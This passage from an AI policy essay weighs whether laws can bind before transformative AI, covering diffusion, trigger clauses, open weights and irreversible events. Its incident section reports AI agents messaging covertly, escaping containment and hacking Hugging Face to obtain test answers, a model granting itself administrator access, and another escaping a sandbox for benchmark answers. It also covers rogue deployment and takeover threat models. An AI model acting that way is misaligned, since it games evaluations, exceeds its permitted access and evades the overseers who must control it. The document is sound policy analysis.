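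Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would have this result. They argue that better technical design cannot remove limits outside the system, such as the need for real-world data or for permission to experiment on people. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. In *AGI is not a milestone* they accept that self-improvement could bring some sudden effects even if wide diffusion stayed slow, and they call for early warning systems. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement, a view that is harder to maintain now that AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

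In the simplified model above, output has a ceiling only while people do part of the work. AI research may need less human work than medicine does, because a new training method needs no patients and usually no permit. This makes the AI Futures Project more persuasive about AI companies and Narayanan and Kapoor more persuasive about hospitals. They could both be right, and AI might advance very quickly inside a few companies while most workplaces change slowly. Laws on workplaces would then still take effect in time, but laws on what those companies do with their own models might not.

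A slow start also does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for drawing that conclusion, and suggests that the effects may be gradual only at first.

### Harm from a few early users

Studies of diffusion measure what typical users do, but a few unusual users may be enough to cause great harm. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably object that many of these people were curious early adopters who had not yet changed how they worked. But the risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people have access. If one user in a million wanted to build a weapon (an invented rate), 100 million users would include 100 such people.

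The seizure of power that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear might not require any outside users. A group inside a government or an AI company could use AI to seize power while most firms were still deciding whether to buy it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would counter misuse by putting defences where attacks land. They give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords, which email filters and secure browsers stop better than restrictions on writing emails would. In its reply, the AI Futures Project agrees that controls on AI systems are valuable early on, but it compares a hostile superintelligence to a foreign intelligence service, which ordinary security measures cannot stop. Even against human attackers, the defences have to be in place before the attack. A law requiring them can still be useful if it comes after the AI system's release, but it can't wait for AI to spread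 slowly through the economy.

### Leicht's argument about the period after AGI

Even if governments have time to legislate after AGI, they may use it badly. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the period between the wide deployment of AGI and the development of superintelligence will be the most important and most dangerous time for AI policy.

He argues that policy can greatly change how superintelligence turns out. Today's most capable systems need so much computing power and electricity that they are hard to hide, so a capable state could influence whether anyone builds a superintelligence, who does, and under what conditions. But he thinks good policy on superintelligence will become viable only after AGI is widely deployed. Until then, few politicians will take proposals on the necessary scale seriously, and nobody will know enough about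 the path from AGI to superintelligence to write sensible ones. He says most specific proposals so far have turned out to be inapplicable.

Leicht openly states that this argument depends on there being no rapid intelligence explosion. He expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take at least years, because companies will need time to deploy AGI, build more computing capacity and make further scientific breakthroughs. If AI improved itself from AGI to superintelligence in a few weeks, the period he describes would hardly exist.

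The danger is that AGI would disrupt politics just as politicians became willing to act. Leicht's first fear is that AI agents that can replace remote workers might take a large share of white-collar jobs in rich countries. The losses would fall on young people and on wealthy, politically influential groups in every region. Governments under that pressure might crack down on AI indiscriminately or adopt social policies they cannot sustain.

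He also expects trouble between countries. Those without access to the best AI could fall behind quickly, particularly if their economies depend on selling remote digital work. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI might attack first. Leicht compares this to Germany in 1914 and to Japan and Russia in 1904, when fear of a rival's technological progress fuelled escalation.

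Finally, governments may fail to keep up. Some officials already understand too little about AI to regulate it well. A dramatic incident might get their attention, but Leicht expects so many warnings at once that officials would struggle to tell which ones mattered. By the time they could, it might be too late to build the capacity to respond.

In 2026, before AGI was widely deployed, American and British politicians called for a ban on superintelligence. This weakens one part of the argument, because Leicht expected politicians to propose such drastic measures later. But neither country has adopted a ban, so he may still be right about when such measures can pass.

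A more serious difficulty is that his period begins when AGI has spread widely, which may be long after a company first builds it. Suppose a company builds AGI in 2028, a company builds superintelligence in 2031, and AGI spreads widely enough to disrupt politics only in 2033. Slow diffusion would have kept the public calm until two years after the chance to act had passed. It gives legislators longer to deal with AI in workplaces, but it can also delay the public pressure that would make them deal with superintelligence.

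Leicht's argument is also a weaker defence of today's laws than it first appears, because he places a high value on laws that governments pass after AGI, while C in the formula is the value of a law that already exists by then. He recommends working now on AI's effects on jobs, fair access to AI across countries, and governments' ability to understand and manage the technology. A law that gives a regulator expert staff and the power to inspect AI companies would follow this advice, but detailed rules on building a superintelligence would not, because he thinks nobody yet knows enough to write them.

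## The view that governments should build powers now and write rules later

Leicht's advice to build up governments' expertise before writing detailed rules fits an older argument about technology in general. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive.

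Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but too many other things depend on the car for it to be changed easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that a mature technology has supporters with an interest in keeping it as it is.

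Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict a new technology's effects. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he proposed several ways around the dilemma, including making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping future options open. He admitted that this flexibility usually costs a lot. Croy objects that if prediction really is hopeless, nobody can tell how much to spend on flexibility. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, or known that it would be worth paying. Croy thinks people can usually predict a technology's effects to some degree, and that any sensible case for flexibility depends on this.

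### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should keep their options open on AI by avoiding heavy regulation for now and quickly building the ability to regulate well later. They base this on four assumptions. The two described at the start are that transformative AI may come within ten years and that institutions take years to build. The third is that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them. The fourth is that a technology with so much military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.

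The strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They think almost any public expense is justified, even if a given measure has a 95 percent chance of being wasted, because the stakes are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. This answers Croy's question about how much flexibility to buy, at least where money is concerned. It works less well for legislators' time, because a bigger budget can't increase it.

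Winter and Bullock's first measure is to collect information. Transparency duties require companies to publish facts about their models, while reporting duties require companies to report them confidentially to a government agency. The California and New York laws consist mainly of transparency duties. Winter and Bullock would add federal reporting duties, because states generally lack the capacity to protect and use sensitive details. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, which would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Once such duties are in place, Winter and Bullock would have auditors check whether a company's safety plans are adequate and whether the company follows them.

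Employees often know about a danger before the government does. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address them. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect employees who report serious dangers even when no company has broken a law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law.

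Governments also need people who can understand what they learn. Winter and Bullock want to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, in law and increase its funding. Its British counterpart receives ten times as much as it does now, according to Bullock (2026). Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire more experts than current rules require, and suggest a reserve corps of industry specialists whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They want agencies and allied governments to share their findings.

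A government can't control how a model is used if a foreign state has stolen its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Winter and Bullock therefore want detailed federal security standards that would be voluntary, but that companies would have to meet to win federal contracts. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, compare this arrangement to the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for its suppliers.

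Legal definitions should be easy to update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the figure in SB 1047 would have taken a new bill, while an agency with the power to set the definition could have acted much faster.

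Finally, Winter and Bullock oppose premature preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws before deciding what should replace them. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so Winter and Bullock expected such a ban to last, with no federal law to fill the gap. They want Congress to take over eventually, but Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that it must do so now, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any such law would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

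Winter and Bullock warn that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable to start recruiting experts and setting up secure testing, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. A government that has to improvise is also more likely to regulate too harshly, or to harm the industry without protecting the public.

This kind of law has an unusually high C in the formula, because a team that can test AI models is still useful after transformative AI arrives, even if the first such system surprises everyone. But B is lower than it looks, since a test doesn't prevent any harm until somebody acts on the result.

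### Objections to building the powers

Winter and Bullock answer four objections. The first is that regulators given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that the measures they propose don't lend themselves to abuse. Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, endorses all their recommendations in *Import AI 456* but doubts this reply. He warns that a sufficiently motivated government can use a power far more forcefully than its drafters intended. The government soon did this to Anthropic, using export controls to make it disable two models.

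Flexible powers may also weaken democracy, since an agency that can skip public consultation to react faster hears less from the public. Winter and Bullock accept this tension but argue that an unprepared government might do something much less democratic in an emergency, such as taking over AI development in a secret military project.

They are more worried that a government could use AI to entrench itself or punish its opponents, so they deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

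The last objection is that private bodies could regulate AI better. Winter and Bullock like much about this idea, but the leading proposals still need a competent public office to license and supervise the private regulators. A group of companies also can't force a company that leaves to obey its standards.

Their caution about emergency powers means that if an agency discovers a dangerous model, a legislature may still have to pass a rule before anyone can do much about it, and Congress is slow. Bullock's preference for acting on good evidence is reasonable if the evidence arrives years before the harm. In a fast intelligence explosion, a well-staffed agency might see the danger but lack the power to stop it.

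### The case for waiting

Some people who expect superintelligence still want legislators to wait. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. But he said "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape what people build and which rules come next.

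Ball's example is open-source AI. Freely available models might stop a few companies from becoming far too powerful, in which case a safety law that hampered those models would make that danger worse. Or the models might turn out to be terrible, and Ball says nobody knows yet. Wiblin, who interviewed him, lists further reasons to write rules later. AI that keeps learning after its release might need completely different rules depending on how it learns. AGI might also make new kinds of government institution possible, so extending the old ones could be a mistake. And a legislator who imposes a forecast on millions of people should be more certain of it than someone making a private bet.

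Ball allows exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, including transparency, whistleblower protection and defences against biological and cyber attacks. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53 a year later, partly because new reasoning models had impressed him. In practice, his position is close to Winter and Bullock's.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, are more opposed to new statutes. A statute tends to survive even when it works badly, because companies reorganise around it and some people come to depend on it. Its effects can also spread beyond the state that passed it. A Californian rule on furniture flammability became in effect a national standard, and filled homes across the country with flame retardants that may be toxic. If the government also lacks the experts to check what companies submit, the law produces paperwork but little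 safety.

Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Courts already decide who is responsible when a product is defective or a published statement is false, and they can apply the same principles to AI. Courts rule on harm that has already happened, so they don't have to guess what AI will look like in five years.

Responding to harm after it occurs works better for a defamatory chatbot than for an engineered pandemic. Ball himself mocks the idea of suing al-Qaeda afterwards. The case for waiting is strongest where someone can pay for the damage and the next company can learn from it. For the harms that most worry people who expect transformative AI soon, the case depends on some assurance that the law will arrive before the harm.

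### A law that starts when AI can do the compliance work

*AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes a bargain in which supporters of regulation would agree to wait and opponents would commit now to a law that starts later. O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about regulation, but both expect AI to become much more capable. A fixed start date would be hard to agree on because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so they suggest an "automatability trigger", which brings a law into effect only when AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

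Their longer paper, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, includes a sample clause from an imaginary law that would fine anyone who exported certain AI models' weights without permission. The law would cover a model if it took more than $10 million of compute to train and could help a person without advanced training engineer a pathogen. The help would have to raise that person's chance of success by 50 percent or halve the cost, compared with using the internet alone. Today human experts have to test whether a model gives that much help, which a small company might not be able to afford.

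The law would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated checker existed. The checker would have to:

- wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of the models outside the law, and miss no more than 1 percent of those within it
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every company on fair terms
- produce a summary that a human can easily review

Suppose Congress passes this law in January 2027 (all dates and results are invented). In spring the best checker costs $40,000 and misses 4 percent of the dangerous models, so the law does not yet bind. By summer its error rate is below 1 percent, but it still costs $15,000. On 1 September the Secretary certifies a better AI system that does the job for $8,000. The law then binds from 1 October because AI has advanced, without any further action by Congress.

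The human review matters even with such an accurate checker. If 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, a checker with error rates of 1 percent will flag about 10 dangerous models and about 10 safe ones.

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that this kind of trigger limits both mistakes in Collingridge's dilemma, regulating too early and regulating too late. The law can't start too early, because an AI system that can do the compliance work must already be quite advanced. It is also less likely to start too late, since they expect less capable AI to be less dangerous. The trigger limits compliance costs for every company, whereas a threshold based on training compute tends to leave them to rich companies. Anyone who builds a compliance checker would also have a market for it.

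AI can't guard a data centre in person or shorten a required six-month wait before release, so a law made up of duties like these would need another way to start.

### How the clauses compare

A capability-based "if-then" clause also depends on AI's progress, but it puts a rule into effect when a dangerous ability appears. Winter and Bullock recommend such clauses as one way to avoid rigid rules. The table uses more invented dates to compare the two triggers with a fixed date of January 2029.

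| Dangerous ability appears | Cheap checker certified | Fixed date | Automatability trigger | If-then clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | September 2027 | 10 months late | 5 months early | On time at best |
| March 2033 | September 2031 | More than 4 years early | 17 months early | On time at best |
| March 2028 | June 2029 | 10 months late | 16 months late | On time at best |

The if-then clause looks best in the table, but "at best" holds only if somebody detects the ability on the day it appears. If testing takes two months, the rule takes effect two months late, which could be long enough for someone to send model weights abroad before an export law applies.

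A sunset clause does the opposite, ending a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier illustrates the problem it addresses with American rules that require truck drivers who stop on the road to set out warning triangles. A driverless truck might have to carry a person just to do this. But he concedes that legislators often make temporary laws permanent, and that companies may not know whether to prepare for a law that could soon expire. When AI is slow to arrive, a sunset clause can also remove a law just before it is needed. In the second row of the table, a law that expired in January 2032 would have applied for three months under the automatability trigger and ended 14 months before the danger appeared.

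Dickinson and Frazier also recommend "sunrise" clauses, which can delay a law until the regulator has the staff and tests to enforce it. These would fit Winter and Bullock's emphasis on capacity, but a government that disliked a law could keep it from taking effect by not hiring the staff.

### When a trigger is late or disputed

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that their trigger will be late if dangerous abilities arrive before AI can automate compliance, as in the last row of the table. Their sample clause may make a late trigger more likely, because the Secretary needs dangerous models to measure how often a checker misses them. If a checker misses 1 percent of dangerous models, its chance of catching all of *n* models is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches 299. By that standard, the Secretary would need about 300 dangerous models, and a checker that caught every one,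 to be confident that the checker met the limit. Researchers could build test models on purpose, but they would then be making hundreds of models that help people engineer pathogens, the kind of model whose spread the law is meant to prevent.

The decision also belongs to a politician. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that their sample law doesn't require the Secretary to certify a checker, so an administration opposed to regulation could delay the law for years. They say legislators could add such a requirement, but a company could still go to court over which models the Secretary used to measure the error rates. The companies best able to build a cheap checker may also be the ones the law would bind, and they could keep the law from taking effect by charging $11,000 for the checker.

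If-then clauses have a similar weakness. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that their conditions will be either vague or easy to manipulate. If a panel of experts decides when a rule takes effect, companies can't predict when that will be. If the rule depends on a specific test, a developer might train its model to do badly on that test. Waiting for effects on jobs or economic growth would avoid this, but a small technical advance could make AI dangerous before those effects appeared in the statistics. Leicht also doubts that politicians will pass such laws, because they get little credit for a law that does nothing at first.

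Legislators could reduce these problems by adding a latest start date, so that the law binds when the trigger fires or in January 2029, whichever comes first. In the last row of the table, the law would then start six months earlier, though still ten months late. A latest start date would also stop a reluctant Secretary from delaying the law forever. But opponents of early regulation would lose part of what they gained from the bargain, because the law could start while compliance was still expensive.

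## Which AI events cannot be undone, and which rules each would defeat

A law that starts ten months late can still work if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. If a company offers a dangerous AI model only through its own website, an authority that gains its powers later can order the company to withdraw it. That order achieves very little if the company has already published the model's weights, because anyone can download and run the model. An event therefore defeats a rule only if the rule was meant to prevent it, nobody can reverse it, and it happens before authorities can enforce the rule.

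The table applies this test to six events. They differ greatly in how much law they leave in force.

| Event | Why it is hard to undo | Rules it makes moot | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | Nobody can recall the copies | Release conditions for that model | Rules on hosting, use and later models |
| Theft of weights | The thief can hide copies | Security and release rules for that model | Duties to report the theft, security rules for later models |
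| A model copying itself out | No company runs the copy | The developer's duties as its operator | Duties to report the escape, rules on data centres |
| Release of an engineered pathogen | It reproduces | Rules against helping anyone make it | Public health law, rules against a second release |
| Seizure of a state with AI help | The group controls the police and courts | That state's limits on power | Other states' laws |
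| Takeover by misaligned AI | Nobody has the power to reverse it | All of them | None |

### Publication of weights

Companies regularly publish model weights. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It then put them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Before it published the weights, Moonshot could still have changed the model or withdrawn it. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) points out that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Users can also quickly remove an open model's safeguards, according to Forkast's coverage of the earlier Kimi K3.

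Publishing a model's weights defeats any rule that relies on the developer's control of the model, such as a duty to monitor users or block dangerous requests. Hacking with the model is still a crime, though, and a government can still regulate the companies that host it. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold, so most people will probably use a model of this size through a hosting company.

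Hosting rules will weaken as computing gets cheaper. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a hypothetical workload that costs $100,000 today would cost at most about $6,000 in two years and $1,600 in three. Eventually many users will be able to run the model themselves.

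Moonshot's main precaution was to remove material on cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the model. On its own test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the published version solved 81 percent and K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The published model thus kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

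Moonshot reports that another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. If that is accurate, a law that made Moonshot withhold K3.1 Pro would have kept little new hacking ability from the public. Publishing one model therefore also weakens the case for release controls on later models that are no more dangerous.

How soon a dangerous ability reaches open models depends on how far they trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 he put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the lag on its index of general capability has averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length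 of the tasks models can finish.

The lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The lag also varies by ability. The Decoder reported that K3 came close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in hacking and mathematics. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while leading American models reached step 28.5. But Moonshot announced the much stronger K3.1 Pro only three months after K3.

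If open models lag closed ones by four months, then once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, a legislature has about four months to stop the first open model that shares it. California's SB 53 took three months just to apply after it was signed, and the other American laws took longer. A release rule will therefore almost certainly be too late unless lawmakers pass it before anyone has seen the danger. Lawmakers must also be willing to pass one, and according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

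### Theft, and models that copy themselves

A model can be stolen or leaked even if its developer never meant to release it. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns that a company might build a dangerous model by accident, or deliberately to improve its safety methods, and then lose control of it in this way. It gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, whose weights spread without Meta intending it. Pre-deployment rules, which a developer must meet before releasing a system or putting it to use, may never apply to such a model. The article therefore recommends that governments decide which systems are too risky to develop at all.

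Theft is usually easier to limit than publication, because fewer people have the weights at first and a thief may want to keep them secret. That secrecy also makes it harder to know whether every copy has been recovered. A stolen model loses value as others catch up. If open models are four months behind closed ones, a thief who steals a newly released closed model gains about four months over someone who waits for an open equivalent. The gain is larger if the model is unreleased, or if the thief uses it to build a better one. A security law that comes too late for one theft can still protect later models, which will probably be more dangerous.

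A model might also copy itself to computers that its developer does not control. The developer could then neither monitor the copy nor switch it off, so its continuing duties would be of little use. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research institute that tests AI models, examined an earlier step, which it calls a "rogue deployment", in which a set of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

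A company can reverse a rogue deployment on its own computers if it finds the deployment and still controls the machines. This becomes much harder once the model's weights have been copied elsewhere, so a duty to look for rogue deployments is most valuable before that happens. If a copy gets out, the duty to report incidents becomes more important, because data centres can't look for a model that nobody has told them about.

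### How OpenAI and Hugging Face contained an attack

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what people can still do when a developer keeps control of the model. In May, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server and found a way onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams saw some of this in late May. The leaders who responded to a security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

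On 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to one of those tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

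Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed the police. OpenAI stopped the test runs. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model behind most of the attack and barred its researchers from using it. These steps worked because the agents depended on a model that OpenAI ran itself.

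The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records no theft of customer data, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. But OpenAI's agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. They also left material on OpenAI's systems that another internal model used to give itself administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

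OpenAI never intended to release this model, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered it, though a rule on internal use could have. The attack happened during the kind of safety testing that many AI laws encourage, and OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability. A law that requires such tests should therefore also require companies to run them securely.

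If an open model did the same thing, no company could deactivate every copy. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for a similar but much smaller incident, in which it escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July models soon.

But open models also helped the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, whose safety filters blocked the material because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. A law that keeps open models from the public would have to give defenders another way to get this help, for example by requiring developers to give them special access.

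### A pathogen, a seizure of power and an AI takeover

An engineered pathogen can go on spreading after the police have arrested everyone who made it. Public health measures might end the outbreak, but they can't reverse the deaths. Rules meant to keep AI from helping the culprits can no longer prevent that attack, and liability is little use if the damage exceeds what anyone can pay. Vaccination, quarantine and controls on laboratories still matter, partly because others may try to copy the attack.

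Attackers also need time after a model's release to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Suppose a company publishes a model that can help with this a year before any release rule applies. The rule would come too late for that model, but a law that requires suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their orders could still prevent the attack. One irreversible event often makes another more likely without making it inevitable, so laws that apply between the two can be very valuable.

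A group's seizure of a state is harder to reverse because the people who would enforce the law then answer to the group that broke it. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems did most of the work of soldiers and officials, a regime might last much longer than past ones. This could lead to lock-in, a situation that is very hard to change for a very long time. The country's rules on AI might stay in force, but only where they suited the group.

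Other countries' laws would still apply outside its territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. These measures would make theft and misuse somewhat harder to prevent, because weights or dangerous help could leak from any organisation with access.

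A successful takeover by misaligned AI would leave no human authority able to enforce anything. This case is the basis for the argument that only alignment needs work now. But an AI might first have to escape its developer or gain control of more computers. Rules on monitoring and reporting could be valuable while it does so, if that takes long enough for anyone to act.

### How AI research could speed itself up

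How long such periods last depends on how fast AI improves. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, multiply three yearly growth rates to estimate the growth of "effective compute". Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on chips, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result to about a third. This gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase per year. A tenfold increase does not make AI ten times as capable, and nobody knows exactly how much it improves AI's abilities.

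The feedback could raise this rate. If AI systems find better algorithms, a company can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and may find the next improvements sooner. Genewein and colleagues think the effect would probably be largest if AI did all of the research, but it can begin earlier, for example when one model produces training data for the next.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen abruptly. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. AI's contribution can therefore go from negligible to dominant in a few years. For example, if AI did work equal to 1 percent of human research and its output grew tenfold each year, it would match human researchers in two years.

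The main question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In the table below, AI's effective research ability doubles ten times, and the first doubling takes a year. All the figures are invented.

| Each doubling takes | All ten take | The last five take |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 2 years | About 3 weeks |
| 20% less time | 4½ years | 13 months |
| The same time | 10 years | 5 years |
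| 20% more time | 26 years | 18½ years |

In the first row, progress looks slow for a year and then becomes too fast for most governments to follow. The last five doublings together take less than a third of the time OpenAI took to discover what its agents were doing on its own server. The first two rows are examples of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity would in theory become infinite by a fixed date. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits to slow this growth long before that date, but nobody knows when. Each doubling could also take longer than the last, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments and the easiest discoveries may come first.

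MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger by imagining that the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, while people still thought at their normal speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Genewein and colleagues also think a series of transformations may be more likely to follow AGI than a single one. If so, a law that comes too late for the first could still be in time for the second, unless the first brought a takeover or a permanent dictatorship.

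### What would show whether the interval is weeks or years

AI has only just begun to automate AI research, according to Genewein and colleagues, so most of the useful evidence is still to come. For example, researchers could test each new generation of AI models by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that is too new for the models to know.

Suppose, for illustration, that the models' best method brought 10 percent of the improvement that the human method did. A rise to 20 percent a year later would point to a long interval, while a rise to 100 percent would make a short one much more plausible. But a low score would not rule out a short interval, because AI can also speed up research by writing code and running experiments, without inventing new methods.

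Progress in algorithms would be another useful sign, especially at a company whose supply of chips was not growing. If the company kept finding improvements at a faster and faster rate, the feedback would not depend much on new chips, and the interval could be short. If its progress slowed until more chips arrived, the interval would depend on how fast factories and power stations could expand. A company could also measure how much sooner it finishes research projects when AI does more of the work. As with the programmers on GitHub, much more code might lead to only slightly more finished work.

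Outsiders could watch the gap between open and closed models, which averages 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. If a company's AI were rapidly speeding up its research, that gap should grow as the company moved ahead of rivals without comparable systems. But the index can't show a lead that a company keeps internal, as OpenAI did with the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI research is automated, which is fairly cheap and could greatly improve forecasts. AI companies hold most of the figures, so governments may need to require companies to report them, and reporting would have to start early enough to show a trend.

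If the dangerous period lasts three weeks, a government can use only legal duties already in force, and only if an authority can give orders within days. California's DMV was that fast with Waymo, but the EU's AI Office would spend all three weeks preparing its first requests for information. If the period begins now and lasts five years, even the EU duties for high-risk AI systems that take effect in August 2028 would apply for more than half of it.

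## Whether developers change their conduct before a law binds them

A law that will bind in a year can still help with a danger that comes next month if companies have already started to comply. Anticipatory compliance means doing what a law will require before it binds, because you expect it to bind. This is A in the formula above, the part of a law's value that counts whether the law or the AI comes first. It is hard to measure because it depends on a company's reason for acting. A company that tested its models in 2025 and had to test them in 2026 may have been responding to the law, or it may have been testing them all along.

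### Why a company might start early, or wait

The simplest reason for developers to start complying early is that the work takes time. After California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advised developers to begin drafting a safety framework, a document that explains how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Their article, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, also recommended procedures for reporting incidents, an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns and a review of employment contracts. A company can write a document in a few weeks, but it may need longer than the three months California allowed before the law took effect to build a team that can detect and investigate incidents.

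If a law applies from January, a developer that releases a model in November will still be selling it then, so it may be cheaper to test the model properly once than to redo the tests later. Customers with legal duties of their own may ask for the test results before they sign a contract. Investors and insurers also have reason to ask, since they could lose money if the developer is unprepared.

Lawmakers may delay or override a law before it binds developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California delayed another AI law, a transparency law due to take effect in January 2026. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that members of Congress kept introducing bills to override state AI laws, although the bills seemed unlikely to pass.

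Suppose that careful preparation costs $1 million, a last-minute rush costs $1.3 million, and a law has a probability q of being repealed before it binds. Waiting then costs 1.3 × (1 − q) million dollars on average, which is less than $1 million if q exceeds about 23 percent. These costs are invented, but they show that a company that intends to obey a law can still have good reason to put off preparing for it.

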